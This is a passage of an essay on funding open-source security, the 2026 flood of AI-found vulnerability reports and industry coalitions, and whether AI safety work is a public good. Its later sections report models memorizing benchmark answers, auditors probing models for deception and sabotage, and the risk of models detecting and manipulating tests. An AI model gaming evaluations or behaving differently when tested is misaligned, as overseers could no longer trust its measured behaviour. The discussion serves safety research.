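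Conti and colleagues attribute the fall in new repositories to crowding out, in which payment weakens a developer's own motivation. Many developers write free code because they enjoy it or want to help. Once paid, they may start to see it as a job and judge it by what it pays. In a theory by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, an offer of money can also discourage people by suggesting that the task is unpleasant or that the payer doubts their motivation.

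Zhang and colleagues surveyed developers who had not signed up for sponsorship, and 38 percent of the 202 who answered said they didn't contribute for money. One feared that payment would bring pressure to build whatever the sponsors wanted. Such developers might well lose interest if they became paid workers, but they are the least likely to accept a sponsor, so we can learn little about them from the sponsorship data.

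Disappointment with the money is another possible explanation for the drop in activity. Only about a fifth of the sponsored developers in Zhang and colleagues' survey were satisfied with the income. To test this explanation, Conti and colleagues used GitHub's offer to match up to $5,000 of a developer's donations in the first year. If small sums were the problem, activity should have dropped further when the matching stopped. They found no clear further drop, but the test is weak because they assumed matching ended one year after a first sponsorship. GitHub stopped accepting people into the matching scheme in January 2020, so developers who joined GitHub Sponsors later had no matching to lose.

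Sponsorship can also bring new duties. Many developers promise sponsors priority help with bugs, and some offer an hour of advice. Keeping those promises takes time away from new projects, even if the developer enjoys programming as much as ever. Some developers may also work hard to attract a sponsor and relax once they have one. Conti and colleagues think this unlikely because commits held steady, but their estimate for commits is too imprecise to rule it out.

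None of the studies measured motivation before and after payment, so crowding out is only one possible explanation of the results. If it happens, it may harm maintenance less than other work. Medappa and colleagues found signs of it in the writing of new code, among the contributors most involved in open source. They suggest that sponsorship increases maintenance because maintenance is less rewarding in itself, which leaves less enjoyment for money to displace.

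Funding can also affect contributors who don't receive it. The *Practitioner Guide* from CHAOSS, a Linux Foundation project that develops measures of open-source health, warns of conflict when a project pays some contributors and not others. Volunteers may see less reason to answer bug reports if someone else is paid to do it. Studies that follow only sponsored developers would miss this effect.

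Most of these findings concern modest donations, so they are poor guides to what a full-time salary would do.

### Funding and security scores

Meyers and Brackett (2024) tried to link funding to security in *O$$ Security*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research organisation. They examined the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages and the 1,000 npm packages with the most dependent packages. An automated tool searched for evidence of funding, and OpenSSF's Scorecard rated each project's security practices from 0 to 10.

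| Source of funding | Average score, Python | Average score, npm |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any | 5.58 | 4.26 |
| GitHub Sponsors, to a leading contributor | 5.52 | 4.31 |
| GitHub Sponsors, to the project's organisation | 6.01 | 5.68 |
| Open Collective, a fundraising site | 6.36 | 5.42 |
| Tidelift | 6.55 | 4.34 |

Meyers and Brackett answer "kind of" to the question of whether more money means better security. Funded Python packages scored 0.41 points higher than unfunded ones, but funded npm packages did no better. Gifts to organisations, unlike gifts to individuals, were associated with higher scores for both Python and npm packages. Packages with several funders also tended to score higher, though only 21 of the Python packages had three or more.

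All these figures describe a single point in time. A project with good habits and an active team is more likely to ask for money and get it, so the habits may have come before the funding, as Meyers and Brackett point out.

The "none found" group may include some of the best-supported projects, because the search tool didn't look for employers who pay staff to work on a package. Staff time makes up most of what companies report investing in open source, so this is a large omission. If companies' staff improve the projects they work on, the omission would make funding look less useful than it is.

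Scorecard is an imperfect measure of security. If a project pays for an audit and repairs every flaw it finds, its score may not change. Scorecard can also miss a good security policy because the file has an unexpected name. Tidelift requires the projects it pays to have such a policy, and its npm packages scored 6.5 points higher than unfunded ones on that check, but their overall average was almost the same. The higher score on the check shows that maintainers met a condition of their payment. The policy is useful only if it helps people report flaws and somebody acts on the reports.

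Meyers and Brackett also cite a Tidelift study that followed projects over time and so gives better evidence that the money came before the improvement. Tidelift paid 26 projects to raise their scores, and over 20 months those scores rose while other projects' scores stayed flat or fell. This shows that maintainers will do specific tasks for pay. More than half of them were either unlikely to continue the work without the payments or neutral about continuing.

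Such results favour paying for specific security work over general support. CHAOSS draws a similar lesson from a 2025 follow-up by Brackett and others, which suggests that general funding may improve security less than targeted support does. But a maintainer who is struggling to pay the rent may need general support first to have time for any security work.

### Which packages to support

A funder with an accurate estimate of what a grant achieves would still have to decide where to spend the money. Tsakpinis and colleagues (May 2026) addressed that choice with their simulation, which identified the 730 Python packages with the greatest effect on others. They assumed that support works and didn't test whether a grant could raise a package's maintenance score.

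Tsakpinis and colleagues also tried a simpler approach. They ranked packages with PageRank, a formula Google developed to rank web pages, which here favours packages that other important packages use. Only 425 of its top 730 packages were also among the 730 on their own list. Their list captured 80 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 70 percent for PageRank's. PageRank's list captured slightly more of the possible decline, 85 percent compared with 82.

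A funder therefore has to decide whether to rescue neglected packages or protect healthy ones that many others depend on. A funder focused on rescue would favour packages with low scores now, while one focused on protection could reasonably pay for a project that seems to be doing well. Before-and-after studies would tend to undervalue protective grants, because a successful one keeps the project as healthy as it was before.

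### Whether funding has reduced serious vulnerabilities

None of these studies shows that funding led to fewer serious vulnerabilities. Walden's study of OpenSSL counted vulnerabilities but had no comparison group, and OpenSSF's figure of 52 vulnerabilities fixed in 2025 also lacks one.

The effect of funding on security is hard to measure partly because serious flaws are seldom found in any one project. Suppose each library has a 2 percent chance a year of having one discovered. Over three years, this would happen in about seven of 110 unfunded projects. If funding halved the risk, it would happen in three or four of 110 funded projects, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need to follow roughly 800 funded and 800 unfunded projects for three years. That is several times as many projects as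 the Sovereign Tech Fund has supported.

People find more flaws once somebody pays them to look. Researchers could allow for this by recording when developers wrote each piece of faulty code, as Walden did for OpenSSL's peak years. A fall in flaws in code written after a grant would be better evidence of safer work than a fall in the total. Researchers could also measure how quickly projects repair known flaws, since repairs happen often enough to study in a smaller group of projects.

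| Study | Design | Outcome | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domenech Burin | Synthetic control, 12 funded and 62 unfunded repositories | Code changes, issues, contributors, releases | More changes and new issues; no significant effect on contributors, releases or closed issues | Only four projects |
| Conti and colleagues, programme launch | Difference-in-differences | New repositories | Up 54% | Individual joining dates unknown |
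| Conti and colleagues, first sponsorship | Comparison with developers who had no sponsor | New repositories | Down 16% as reported | New repositories are not maintenance |
| Medappa and colleagues | Difference-in-differences | Reviews, proposed changes, forum posts | More reviews, fewer questions and answers | Doesn't measure the quality of reviews |
| Zhang and colleagues | Before and after sponsorship | Commits | Tiny rise, then slight decline | No unsponsored comparison group |
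| Meyers and Brackett | Comparison at one point in time | Scorecard rating | Higher for funded Python packages, no difference for npm | Better projects may attract more money |
| Tsakpinis and colleagues | Simulation of 718,750 packages | Maintenance score, weighted by dependent packages | 730 packages account for about 80% of the possible effect | Assumes that support works |

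## How maintainers and funders coped with the 2026 surge in vulnerability reports

In 2026, AI models made security flaws easy to find, but people still had to check each report, approve a repair and release a new version. The surge in reports came from outside open source and affected both funded and unfunded projects, so it is a rough test of whether the money and attention that followed Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz had built any spare capacity for repairs.

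### From poor reports to too many good ones

The earliest complaints were about incorrect reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, used to offer a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. He ended it for good in January 2026 because of a flood of poor AI-written reports, according to Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. A bounty works well when a report takes days of skilled effort. But if a report costs $1 to generate and an accepted one pays $500, sending reports is profitable even if only one in 400 is right. Maintainers who spend half an hour on each of those 400 reports would spend 200 hours in total.

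The reports then improved. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Poireault that the change came in spring, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws, through its Project Glasswing programme. OpenAI followed with programmes of its own. In TFiR's *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours*, however, Robinson dated the first improvement to January or February, so Mythos was probably not the only cause. Stenberg has since come to value AI tools for finding flaws.

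Accurate reports can also overwhelm a project. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The kernel has more paid developers than almost any other open-source project, but they could not stop outside researchers from duplicating each other's work. OpenSSL's team said in August that its security inbox had gone from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. If each took two hours, the monthly workload would rise from 18 hours to 140, most of a full-time job. OpenSSL has far more paid staff than before Heartbleed, so it is much better placed to answer them.

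GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, struggled more. In July it announced three changes, according to a summary quoted by Bachmeyer (2026) on the oss-security mailing list. Its security team would publish flaws after 30 days instead of 90, since most maintainers who fixed a flaw before publication did so in the first 30. The team would stop forwarding reports to GNOME projects that ban AI-generated content, because most reports now contained some. Michael Catanzaro, who had handled the reports for six years, would step down in November and was looking for a successor.

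Published vulnerabilities rose sharply too. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers who receive a private report on GitHub, cites 88,601 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, by 29 October, 125 percent more than by the same date in 2025. The catalogue includes commercial software, and an entry often appears together with a fix, so the count is a better measure of how many flaws were found than of how many were left unfixed. The OpenJS Foundation's entries rose from three in 2025 to almost 150, partly because it took on more projects.

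The quality of reports also remains uneven. Ulises Gascon, who wrote the guide, is one of Alpha-Omega's engineers in residence and works on Node.js. He says that the JavaScript library Lodash closes around 95 percent of the reports it receives, many of which include a demonstration that runs. A demonstration can run and still show something the library was never meant to prevent, and it takes someone who knows the library to judge whether that is the case.

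### How many of the flaws maintainers have fixed

By late May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical, as Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, reports. The share that maintainers have fixed depends heavily on which flaws go into the total:

| Flaws included | Total | Known to be fixed | Share |
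|---|---|---|---|
| High and critical flaws reported to maintainers by late May | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| All flaws reported to maintainers by 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| All Glasswing findings after five months | about 26,000 | 202 | 0.8% |
| Those reported to maintainers and still standing after five months | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |

The May figures are Anthropic's own. The later ones come from the security company VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck's 0.8 percent is easy to misread because about nine in ten of the findings had not reached a maintainer. Anthropic (2026) explains that outside security firms check findings before notifying projects, and that its "candidates" include every hypothesis the model produced before anyone checked it. Most of the queue was therefore with Anthropic and the outside firms rather than with maintainers.

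Nine percent is a fairer measure of what maintainers managed, but still low. The true share is higher, because Anthropic counts only the fixes it knows about, and some of the reports were recent. But if the two sets of counts are comparable, known fixes rose by 105 between late May and the five-month mark, while reported, unfixed flaws rose from about 1,500 to 2,100. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down so they had time to design patches.

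Other figures are harder to verify. In the Linux Foundation (2026) announcement of a new coalition, the chief executive of Endor Labs claimed that maintainers had patched fewer than 5 percent of the "thousands" of validated flaws found in recent months. He gave no data, and his company sells security tools. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic would not release the details needed to explain it.

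Organisations with their own engineers seem to have repaired code much faster. Anthropic reported in its May update that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox, its open-source browser, in April, which suggests that paid staff matter more than whether the code is open. This evidence is only suggestive, because Anthropic chose its examples and a company scanning its own code, unlike a volunteer opening a stranger's report, can decide what to look for and when.

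### Who pays for a report

The May 2026 paper *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* breaks the cost of a repair into stages. Slightly simplified, its formula is

cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) ÷ (N × p)

G is the cost of generating the reports, V the cost of checking them, R the cost of preparing patches and tests, and T the cost of the maintainer's review and release work. N is the number of reports, and p is the share that turn out to be real. AI has sharply reduced G. If finders respond by sending more reports and a smaller share of them are real, the total cost of a fix can rise even as finding vulnerabilities costs less.

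An earlier collaboration on Firefox gives a real value for p. Over two weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities, or 19.6 percent, so its engineers had to read about five reports for each vulnerability. The paper estimates that if an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour and needs half an hour to two hours per report, checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 per real flaw. One Mythos campaign cost under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings. If that means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but they show that checking reports can cost as much as finding the flaws.

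Someone who finds a flaw can check it before reporting it or leave the checking to the maintainer. The finder gets public credit, a bounty or useful publicity either way. Ordinary free riders leave existing work undone, but careless finders create new work, so the surge uses up maintainers' attention, which Eghbal called the scarce part of open source. Some finders are unable to do better. Quincy Castro, security chief at the open-source security company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used AI to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix".

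The paper proposes judging such work by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. Suppose a maintainer receives 100 reports, of which 20 are real. If checking each report takes half an hour and each repair takes two hours, the maintainer spends 90 hours on 20 fixes, or 0.22 fixes an hour. If the finder removes the false reports and attaches tested patches that take an hour each to review and release, the same 20 fixes take 20 hours, or one fix an hour.

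This is a much better measure than the number of flaws found, but a poor target on its own. It counts a trivial repair the same as a critical one, so a finder could improve the score by sending easy fixes. It also ignores volume, since twice as many raw reports would leave the ratio at 0.22 but take another 90 hours of the maintainer's time. And few volunteers record their hours. Two of the paper's three authors work at Bynario, a security start-up, and could gain if companies paid for more thorough analysis, though their reasoning doesn't depend on that.

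### Fixes for everyone and early help for members

At least five industry coalitions formed between May and July to deal with the reports, and the US government started its own programme. A fix released by the original project is a public good, but advance notice of the flaw is a club good because whoever has it can choose which users to tell.

Some secrecy is justified because publishing a flaw before the fix exists helps attackers. Linux distributions have long received early access to fixes through a private mailing list so they can prepare updates. A new coalition is therefore best judged by whether its repairs end up in the shared code and what its members receive in the meantime.

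| Effort | Run by | Who gets early or extra help | Reported progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Members, by tier, and critical infrastructure | Draft tools and thousands of reports by August |
| Athena | Chainguard | Partner companies | Over 2,000 patches by June, by Chainguard's count |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Member companies and Red Hat's customers | $5 billion committed in May |
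| OSERA | A Linux Foundation forum for finance | Financial companies | Formed in June |
| Gold Eagle | US government | US critical infrastructure companies | Launched in July, with a clearinghouse planned |

Akrites, a shared response team that collects reports, removes duplicates and helps projects repair their code, comes closest to serving everyone. The Linux Foundation launched it on 25 June with about 20 members, including Anthropic, Google, JPMorganChase and OpenAI, and seed money from Alpha-Omega. Its director, Perron (2026), wrote on oss-security that by default Akrites will check each finding and have a patch ready before contacting a project. This is close to what the bugonomics paper recommends, because it moves V and R from the maintainer to the finder's side.

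OpenSSF had proposed such a team in its 2022 Mobilization Plan. Robinson, now also Akrites' technical chief, told TFiR that the idea had stalled because the problem didn't seem pressing at the time. Money was not the only obstacle, since companies had pledged about five times what the team would have cost. But the result still fits the free-riding argument, because preparing for a surge would have benefited every user and nobody paid for it until the surge had arrived.

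Each Akrites member pays a fee and lends between one and ten engineers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. Membership has three tiers, whose different benefits serve as selective incentives. Benefits such as committee seats need not harm anyone, but early warnings could put non-members at a disadvantage. The members' open letter, Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, promises to support operators of critical infrastructure before attackers strike, and notes that attackers can use AI to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw. A hospital with advance notice could update in time, while a small business would have to install the patch before attackers worked out how to exploit the flaw. The letter also concedes that a leak becomes more likely with every additional party who knows about an unpatched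 flaw, which limits how many users such a group can safely admit.

By August, Akrites had received thousands of reports, and Robinson estimated that about 30 percent were duplicates. It planned to start taking automated reports in September and to release its platform for anyone to use. It doesn't seem to have published a count of fixes since.

### The maintainer of last resort

Akrites also promised to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer. The promise caused an argument on oss-security in late July and early August, in the thread about GNOME's changes. Eli Schwartz, whose message Perez (2026) quotes, had heard that Akrites would take over projects that didn't fix flaws fast enough. He complained that the Linux Foundation would sooner fork a project than give its maintainers the financial support they had lacked for 20 years. Wheeler (2026),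 who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that the role applied only to packages without an active maintainer.

That answers the charge of a takeover but doesn't define "active". Sebastian Pipping asked how many weeks without a fix would make a maintainer inactive, and the kernel developer Greg KH (2026) could only suggest that Akrites might use a method Alpha-Omega had published. The definition matters because a finished library can look abandoned from outside. Bachmeyer called Akrites' approach "incredibly hostile" and recalled that complaints about an unmaintained project had helped Jia Tan gain control of xz.

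Shepherd (2026) objected that a licence may let others modify the code without letting them use the project's name. Rainbolt (2026) thought this distinction was too fine to matter. He pointed to cJSON, an unmaintained library that would otherwise stay vulnerable permanently, and in which people had used AI to find many flaws. If a licence required a new name, Akrites could choose one, as the Linux Foundation did when it forked the database Redis as Valkey. Rainbolt's argument is stronger where a project is abandoned, though a fork under a new name protects only the users who switch to it.

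Schwartz's complaint about money is harder to dismiss, because members' fees and engineers go to a response team rather than directly to maintainers. Demi Marie Obenour, quoted by Bachmeyer, gives the best defence of that choice. Companies want a guarantee that somebody will fix a flaw within a certain time. A team can keep that promise when one member is ill or on holiday, but a lone maintainer could not, and might refuse such a contract at any price. Obenour adds that the volume of fixes may overwhelm even paid maintainers, so companies might need separate patched versions until the original projects catch up.

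### Coalitions closer to clubs

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainguard, JPMorgan, BNY Team Up to Secure Open Source from AI Threats* reports that Athena, which Chainguard unveiled in mid-June, had processed over 20,000 findings and shipped more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects. These are the company's own figures, and the original projects may not have accepted the patches it shipped. Chainguard's chief executive told Arghire that the aim is to have a fix in place before a flaw becomes public. Partners can also profit from knowing early. In AAP's *Chainguard Adds New Members to Athena Coalition*, a July company release, the security firm Upwind says it will combine "pre-disclosure vulnerability intelligence" with its own monitoring to help organisations find affected systems. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* notes that many of Athena's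 members also joined Akrites, so the same company may be supporting shared repair work and paying for early information about flaws.

Lightwell fits the definition of a club good most closely. A Red Hat engineer told Poireault that its mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers. Members get automatically generated patches, tests, access to the source code to verify fixes, and help managing secrecy before publication (Cyber Magazine, 2026). Red Hat says it also works with the original projects, in which case other users may eventually benefit. IBM and Red Hat's $5 billion commitment is more than 800 times what Alpha-Omega granted in 2025. The comparison is loose because the commitment may cover several years and existing staff, but the theory predicts such a gap when companies can charge for one kind of security and must give away the other.

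The Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA) serves the financial sector. Gold Eagle is supposed to create a clearinghouse that receives reports and coordinates patches for open-source software and American critical infrastructure. A government could serve users who don't belong to any alliance, but the White House says Gold Eagle will use "existing authorities and resources", and CISA, one of the agencies involved, has lost its open-source specialists. TFiR reports that Akrites is in talks with the programme. Coordination could at least prevent the two from sending maintainers the same report.

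Of these efforts, only Athena seems to have published a count of patches by December. The help OpenSSF offers maintainers without requiring them to join anything is more modest. It is a guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI, which the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* announced in November.

### Whether AI will write the fixes too

The backlog may be temporary if AI can also write the fixes. Akrites is building patch-writing into its tools, and OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme is meant to help maintainers check reports and complete fixes. Madelyn Olson, an AWS engineer who helps maintain Valkey, writes in *Security Learnings from the Open Source Front Line* (2026) that AI tools catch bugs in the project and speed up backporting, the tedious job of copying a fix into older versions.

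Patches that are easier to produce reduce R in the bugonomics formula, and good ones also reduce T, because a clear explanation and a test make a change easier to review. But writing the patch is often a small part of the job. Gascon says in Alpha-Omega's guide that the code change is usually small and that newcomers rarely get stuck on it, but struggle to decide whether a report is valid and what to do next. Maintainers also have to test by hand in GitHub's private workspace for security fixes, because it doesn't run a project's automatic tests. GitHub could fix this for every project at once, which might save more time than another source of patches. However, Gascon's experience is mainly with JavaScript, and the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down said they needed time to design patches.

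AI-written code also adds to the work of reviewing. In Valkey's last six-month release cycle, the number of code changes rose by 55 percent and the volume of incoming code by 500 percent, so the average change was nearly four times as large. The bugonomics paper warns that a maintainer can review one security fix by hand but would struggle to understand a hundred, since each may alter how the program behaves. AI can also help with reviewing, and a project with good tests could safely accept much of its advice. A project whose maintainer has left can't accept even a good patch until somebody with the authority to publish a release takes responsibility for it.

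## Arguments over whether AI safety work is a public good

Step 6 of the argument treats shared alignment tools, evaluations and open-weight models as public goods. Some scientists and officials apply the term to AI safety as a whole. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., March 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, compares four international statements and reports from 2024 that use some version of this idea. The public good is safety protocols in one, scientific knowledge in another, and the ability to govern AI in a third.

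They can differ this much because "AI safety" covers methods, software, tests, skilled staff and the result that all of these are meant to achieve. Some of them are public goods and some are not:

| Item | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can non-payers be kept out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published alignment method | No | No | Public good |
| Unpublished alignment method | No | Yes | Club good |
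| Open tool | No, though its maintainers' time runs out | No | Public good |
| Public test set | Yes, if developers train models on it | No | Commons |
| Private test set | Slightly, as developers learn what it contains | Yes | Club good |
| Evaluator's staff time | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Open-weight model | No, though running it takes computing power | No | Public good |
| Lower risk of catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

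An evaluator can't test two companies' models at the same time, and evaluators seem to be scarce. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic thinks wider outside review of its risk reports isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. They reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

*Beyond Private or Public* (2025) calls language models quasi-public goods because a company can serve millions of people at once but can still cut off any of them. This is true of closed models, but a company that releases a model's weights can no longer stop people from using it.

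A club good can also help produce a public good. If a company uses a secret method to make its own model safer, everyone benefits from the lower risk of catastrophe, including people who have never paid the company. Ordinary sales may therefore fund some of the public good.

### How a public test set wears out

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems it had published in August 2024. The problems came from public open-source projects, so AI developers could easily train models on the answers, even by accident. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company used one model to probe three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized details. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem.

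A developer that trains on a test's answers mainly makes its own models' scores less reliable. But people who use the test to compare models are also harmed, because they can't tell which scores come from skill and which from memorization. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that what a score reveals depends partly on the test's age and exposure.

A test can remain useful after it is published. *GIM* (2026) compared 47 model configurations on the public and private parts of a new test and found almost the same ranking on both, with a correlation of about 0.97. Developers probably had little time to train on the public part, so the result may not last.

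AI test sets need maintenance too. OpenAI checked 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them, such as tests that rejected correct answers, even though three experts had reviewed every problem before publication. OpenAI now favours privately written tests, which it calls "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". Keeping tests private makes them useful for longer, but it also stops outsiders from checking the questions.

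### The case that companies underpay

Blomquist and colleagues make the standard argument that safety work will be underprovided. A company bears the whole cost of its safety work, but much of the benefit goes to its rivals and the public, so companies and countries can free ride on one another. They apply this argument mainly to safety knowledge and the protection it provides, rather than to inputs such as computing power, research funding and specialists, which users compete for and owners can withhold.

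They also apply Hirshleifer's distinctions to AI safety. Shared testing standards need contributions from many parties. A breakthrough in proving systems reliable is a best-shot good, since one success could serve everyone. Unsafe development is a weakest-link problem because an accident in one country can harm the rest, and extra money for the most careful laboratory would do little to prevent such an accident.

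*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts a shortage of exploratory research in particular, because it is expensive to start and its results spread to competitors. It suggests that requiring AI developers to buy insurance from a company they jointly own would make them share the cost of this research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

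The arguments over whether AI safety work is a public good rest mostly on theory. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

Blomquist and colleagues have several reservations about their own framing. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and governments that build the most advanced systems may feel less accountable for it. Companies might also invest less in safety if they expected to have to share their findings. Poorer countries may see safety rules as a way to hold back their development. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so sharing it could spread risks as well as protections. For example, tools for understanding a model's internal workings might help developers build a more powerful one.

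### Free riding or a race

Anthropic has publicly changed its policy for reasons of this kind. Until February 2026, it implied that it would pause development if it couldn't keep the risk from its models acceptably low. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

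A company benefits from saying that it can't exercise restraint, so these statements are weak evidence that it can't. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they say Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push harder for regulation. They also note that the old promise had an escape clause and that Anthropic kept its existing protections.

Anthropic's explanation combines free riding with fear of losing a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two in a model of three competing laboratories. Faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, but each laboratory considers only its own share of the added danger. Finishing sooner also improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario in which racing laboratories pass through the most dangerous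 period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent.

By Gan's averaged estimate, the race for the prize explains 65 percent of that difference in risk, and the danger that each laboratory imposes on the others explains the remaining 35 percent. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the race explains only 44 percent. The figures illustrate a scenario and don't estimate the real risk, but the distinction between the two causes matters for funders. In the model, raising the share of computing power that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent reduces the risk only from 75 to 54 percent. A fund like those for open-source software could pay for more safety research, but it wouldn't change the race.

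### The case that competition pays for alignment

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (American Enterprise Institute) that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to make them better behaved. His main evidence is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations to try to provoke deception, sabotage or flattery. A second model scores the result. He reports that over 2025 misaligned behaviour fell substantially in Anthropic's models and that Google and OpenAI also made significant progress.

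Rinehart doesn't say how competition produced this. The most likely explanation is that customers want models that follow instructions and don't deceive them, so companies can earn more by fixing bad behaviour. But he makes an exception for xAI, which competed in the same market, so competition alone isn't enough. Better methods, staff convictions or fear of regulation could also explain the trend. Rinehart warns that it may not continue as models become much more capable.

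A second reason to doubt that companies underpay is that some of them are very large. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states may act as a privileged group in Olson's sense, with enough at stake to pay alone. A large AI developer could be in the same position. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy it by one in 10,000. The reduction is worth $100 million to the developer, so it would pay for a $50 million project even if every rival benefited for free. But if the catastrophe would cost the world $100 trillion, the same reduction is worth $10 billion to the world. The developer would refuse to pay $500 million for it, although the world would gain 20 times that.

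The same self-interest might make developers slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other's progress and would both lose their profits in a disaster. If getting ahead of safety research is dangerous enough, an all-out race is no longer stable, but an arrangement where the leading firm holds back can be. If the danger is low, the firms race, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide what their unreleased models can do.

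This result is more hopeful than Gan's, partly because the laboratories in Gan's model set their research effort once and can't respond to one another. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety research advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so the model can explain restraint but not who would pay for the research.

### Flaws that customers can and cannot see

Customer demand should be most effective at reducing flaws that customers notice and dislike. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot wrongly advises people about cancelling a booking. The mistake hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency has a reason to pay for a more reliable model. In Tsoy's model, competing firms that use AI generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, which supports Rinehart.

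The company that supplies the underlying model may still invest too little in safety, because its safety work benefits all the firms that use the model and it can't recover the full value through its fees. It is in a similar position to the maintainers of a shared library, except that it can charge for access. Tsoy limits the analysis to fairly minor errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

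Customers find it much harder to reward the absence of a flaw they can't see. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* by letting people hand tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, to one of ten AI systems. With no information about quality, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned only slightly from experience. Showing them each system's accuracy helped them avoid bad ones, enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems.

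A published evaluation can therefore expose a hidden flaw so that customers can act on it. Competition then gives developers a reason to fix the flaw, which makes evaluations more valuable than a count of the defects they find would suggest. The experiment concerned accuracy, however, and a tendency to sabotage or deceive is harder to measure. A model might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. Petri scores could then keep improving while the most dangerous behaviour stayed hidden.

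Some flaws are visible but don't bother the customer. If a customer uses an AI system to make sexual images of another person without consent, the customer gets what they asked for and the victim is harmed. Customer demand may discourage the developer from preventing this use.

The privileged-group argument applies better to hidden flaws, because a catastrophe would hurt a large developer whether or not its customers had seen it coming. But the developer has to believe in the danger before it will pay for safety work, and a flaw that nobody can detect is easy to dismiss. The argument also gives little reason to expect a developer to prevent smaller harms, since it may lose almost nothing when other people suffer them.

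### When charity replaces company spending

If companies already have good reasons to pay for some safety work, a charity that funds the same work may just save them money. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) makes this point about governments and foundations. Alignment research often makes a model more useful as well as safer. For example, training a model on people's judgements of its answers can make it better at summarising text, which developers will pay for anyway, and also more likely to refuse harmful requests.

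As with grants to open-source projects, grants for AI safety replace the most company spending where a company is already paying for the work. If a foundation funds part of a developer's planned work on making its model follow instructions, the developer can cut its own budget by the same amount. But if the developer had planned to spend nothing on looking for hidden goals in its models, a grant for that research adds its full amount to total spending.

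The argument therefore holds best for work that companies would soon do themselves and whose results they can use directly. It is weaker if a company spends the money it saves on other safety research, or if the published results help smaller developers that could never have paid for them. It hardly applies to independent evaluation, which is valuable partly because the evaluator doesn't depend on the company. Guest and colleagues advise funders to favour work that reduces large-scale risks a lot relative to how much it improves the product. Their examples include detecting unusual behaviour and creating small, misaligned models to study.

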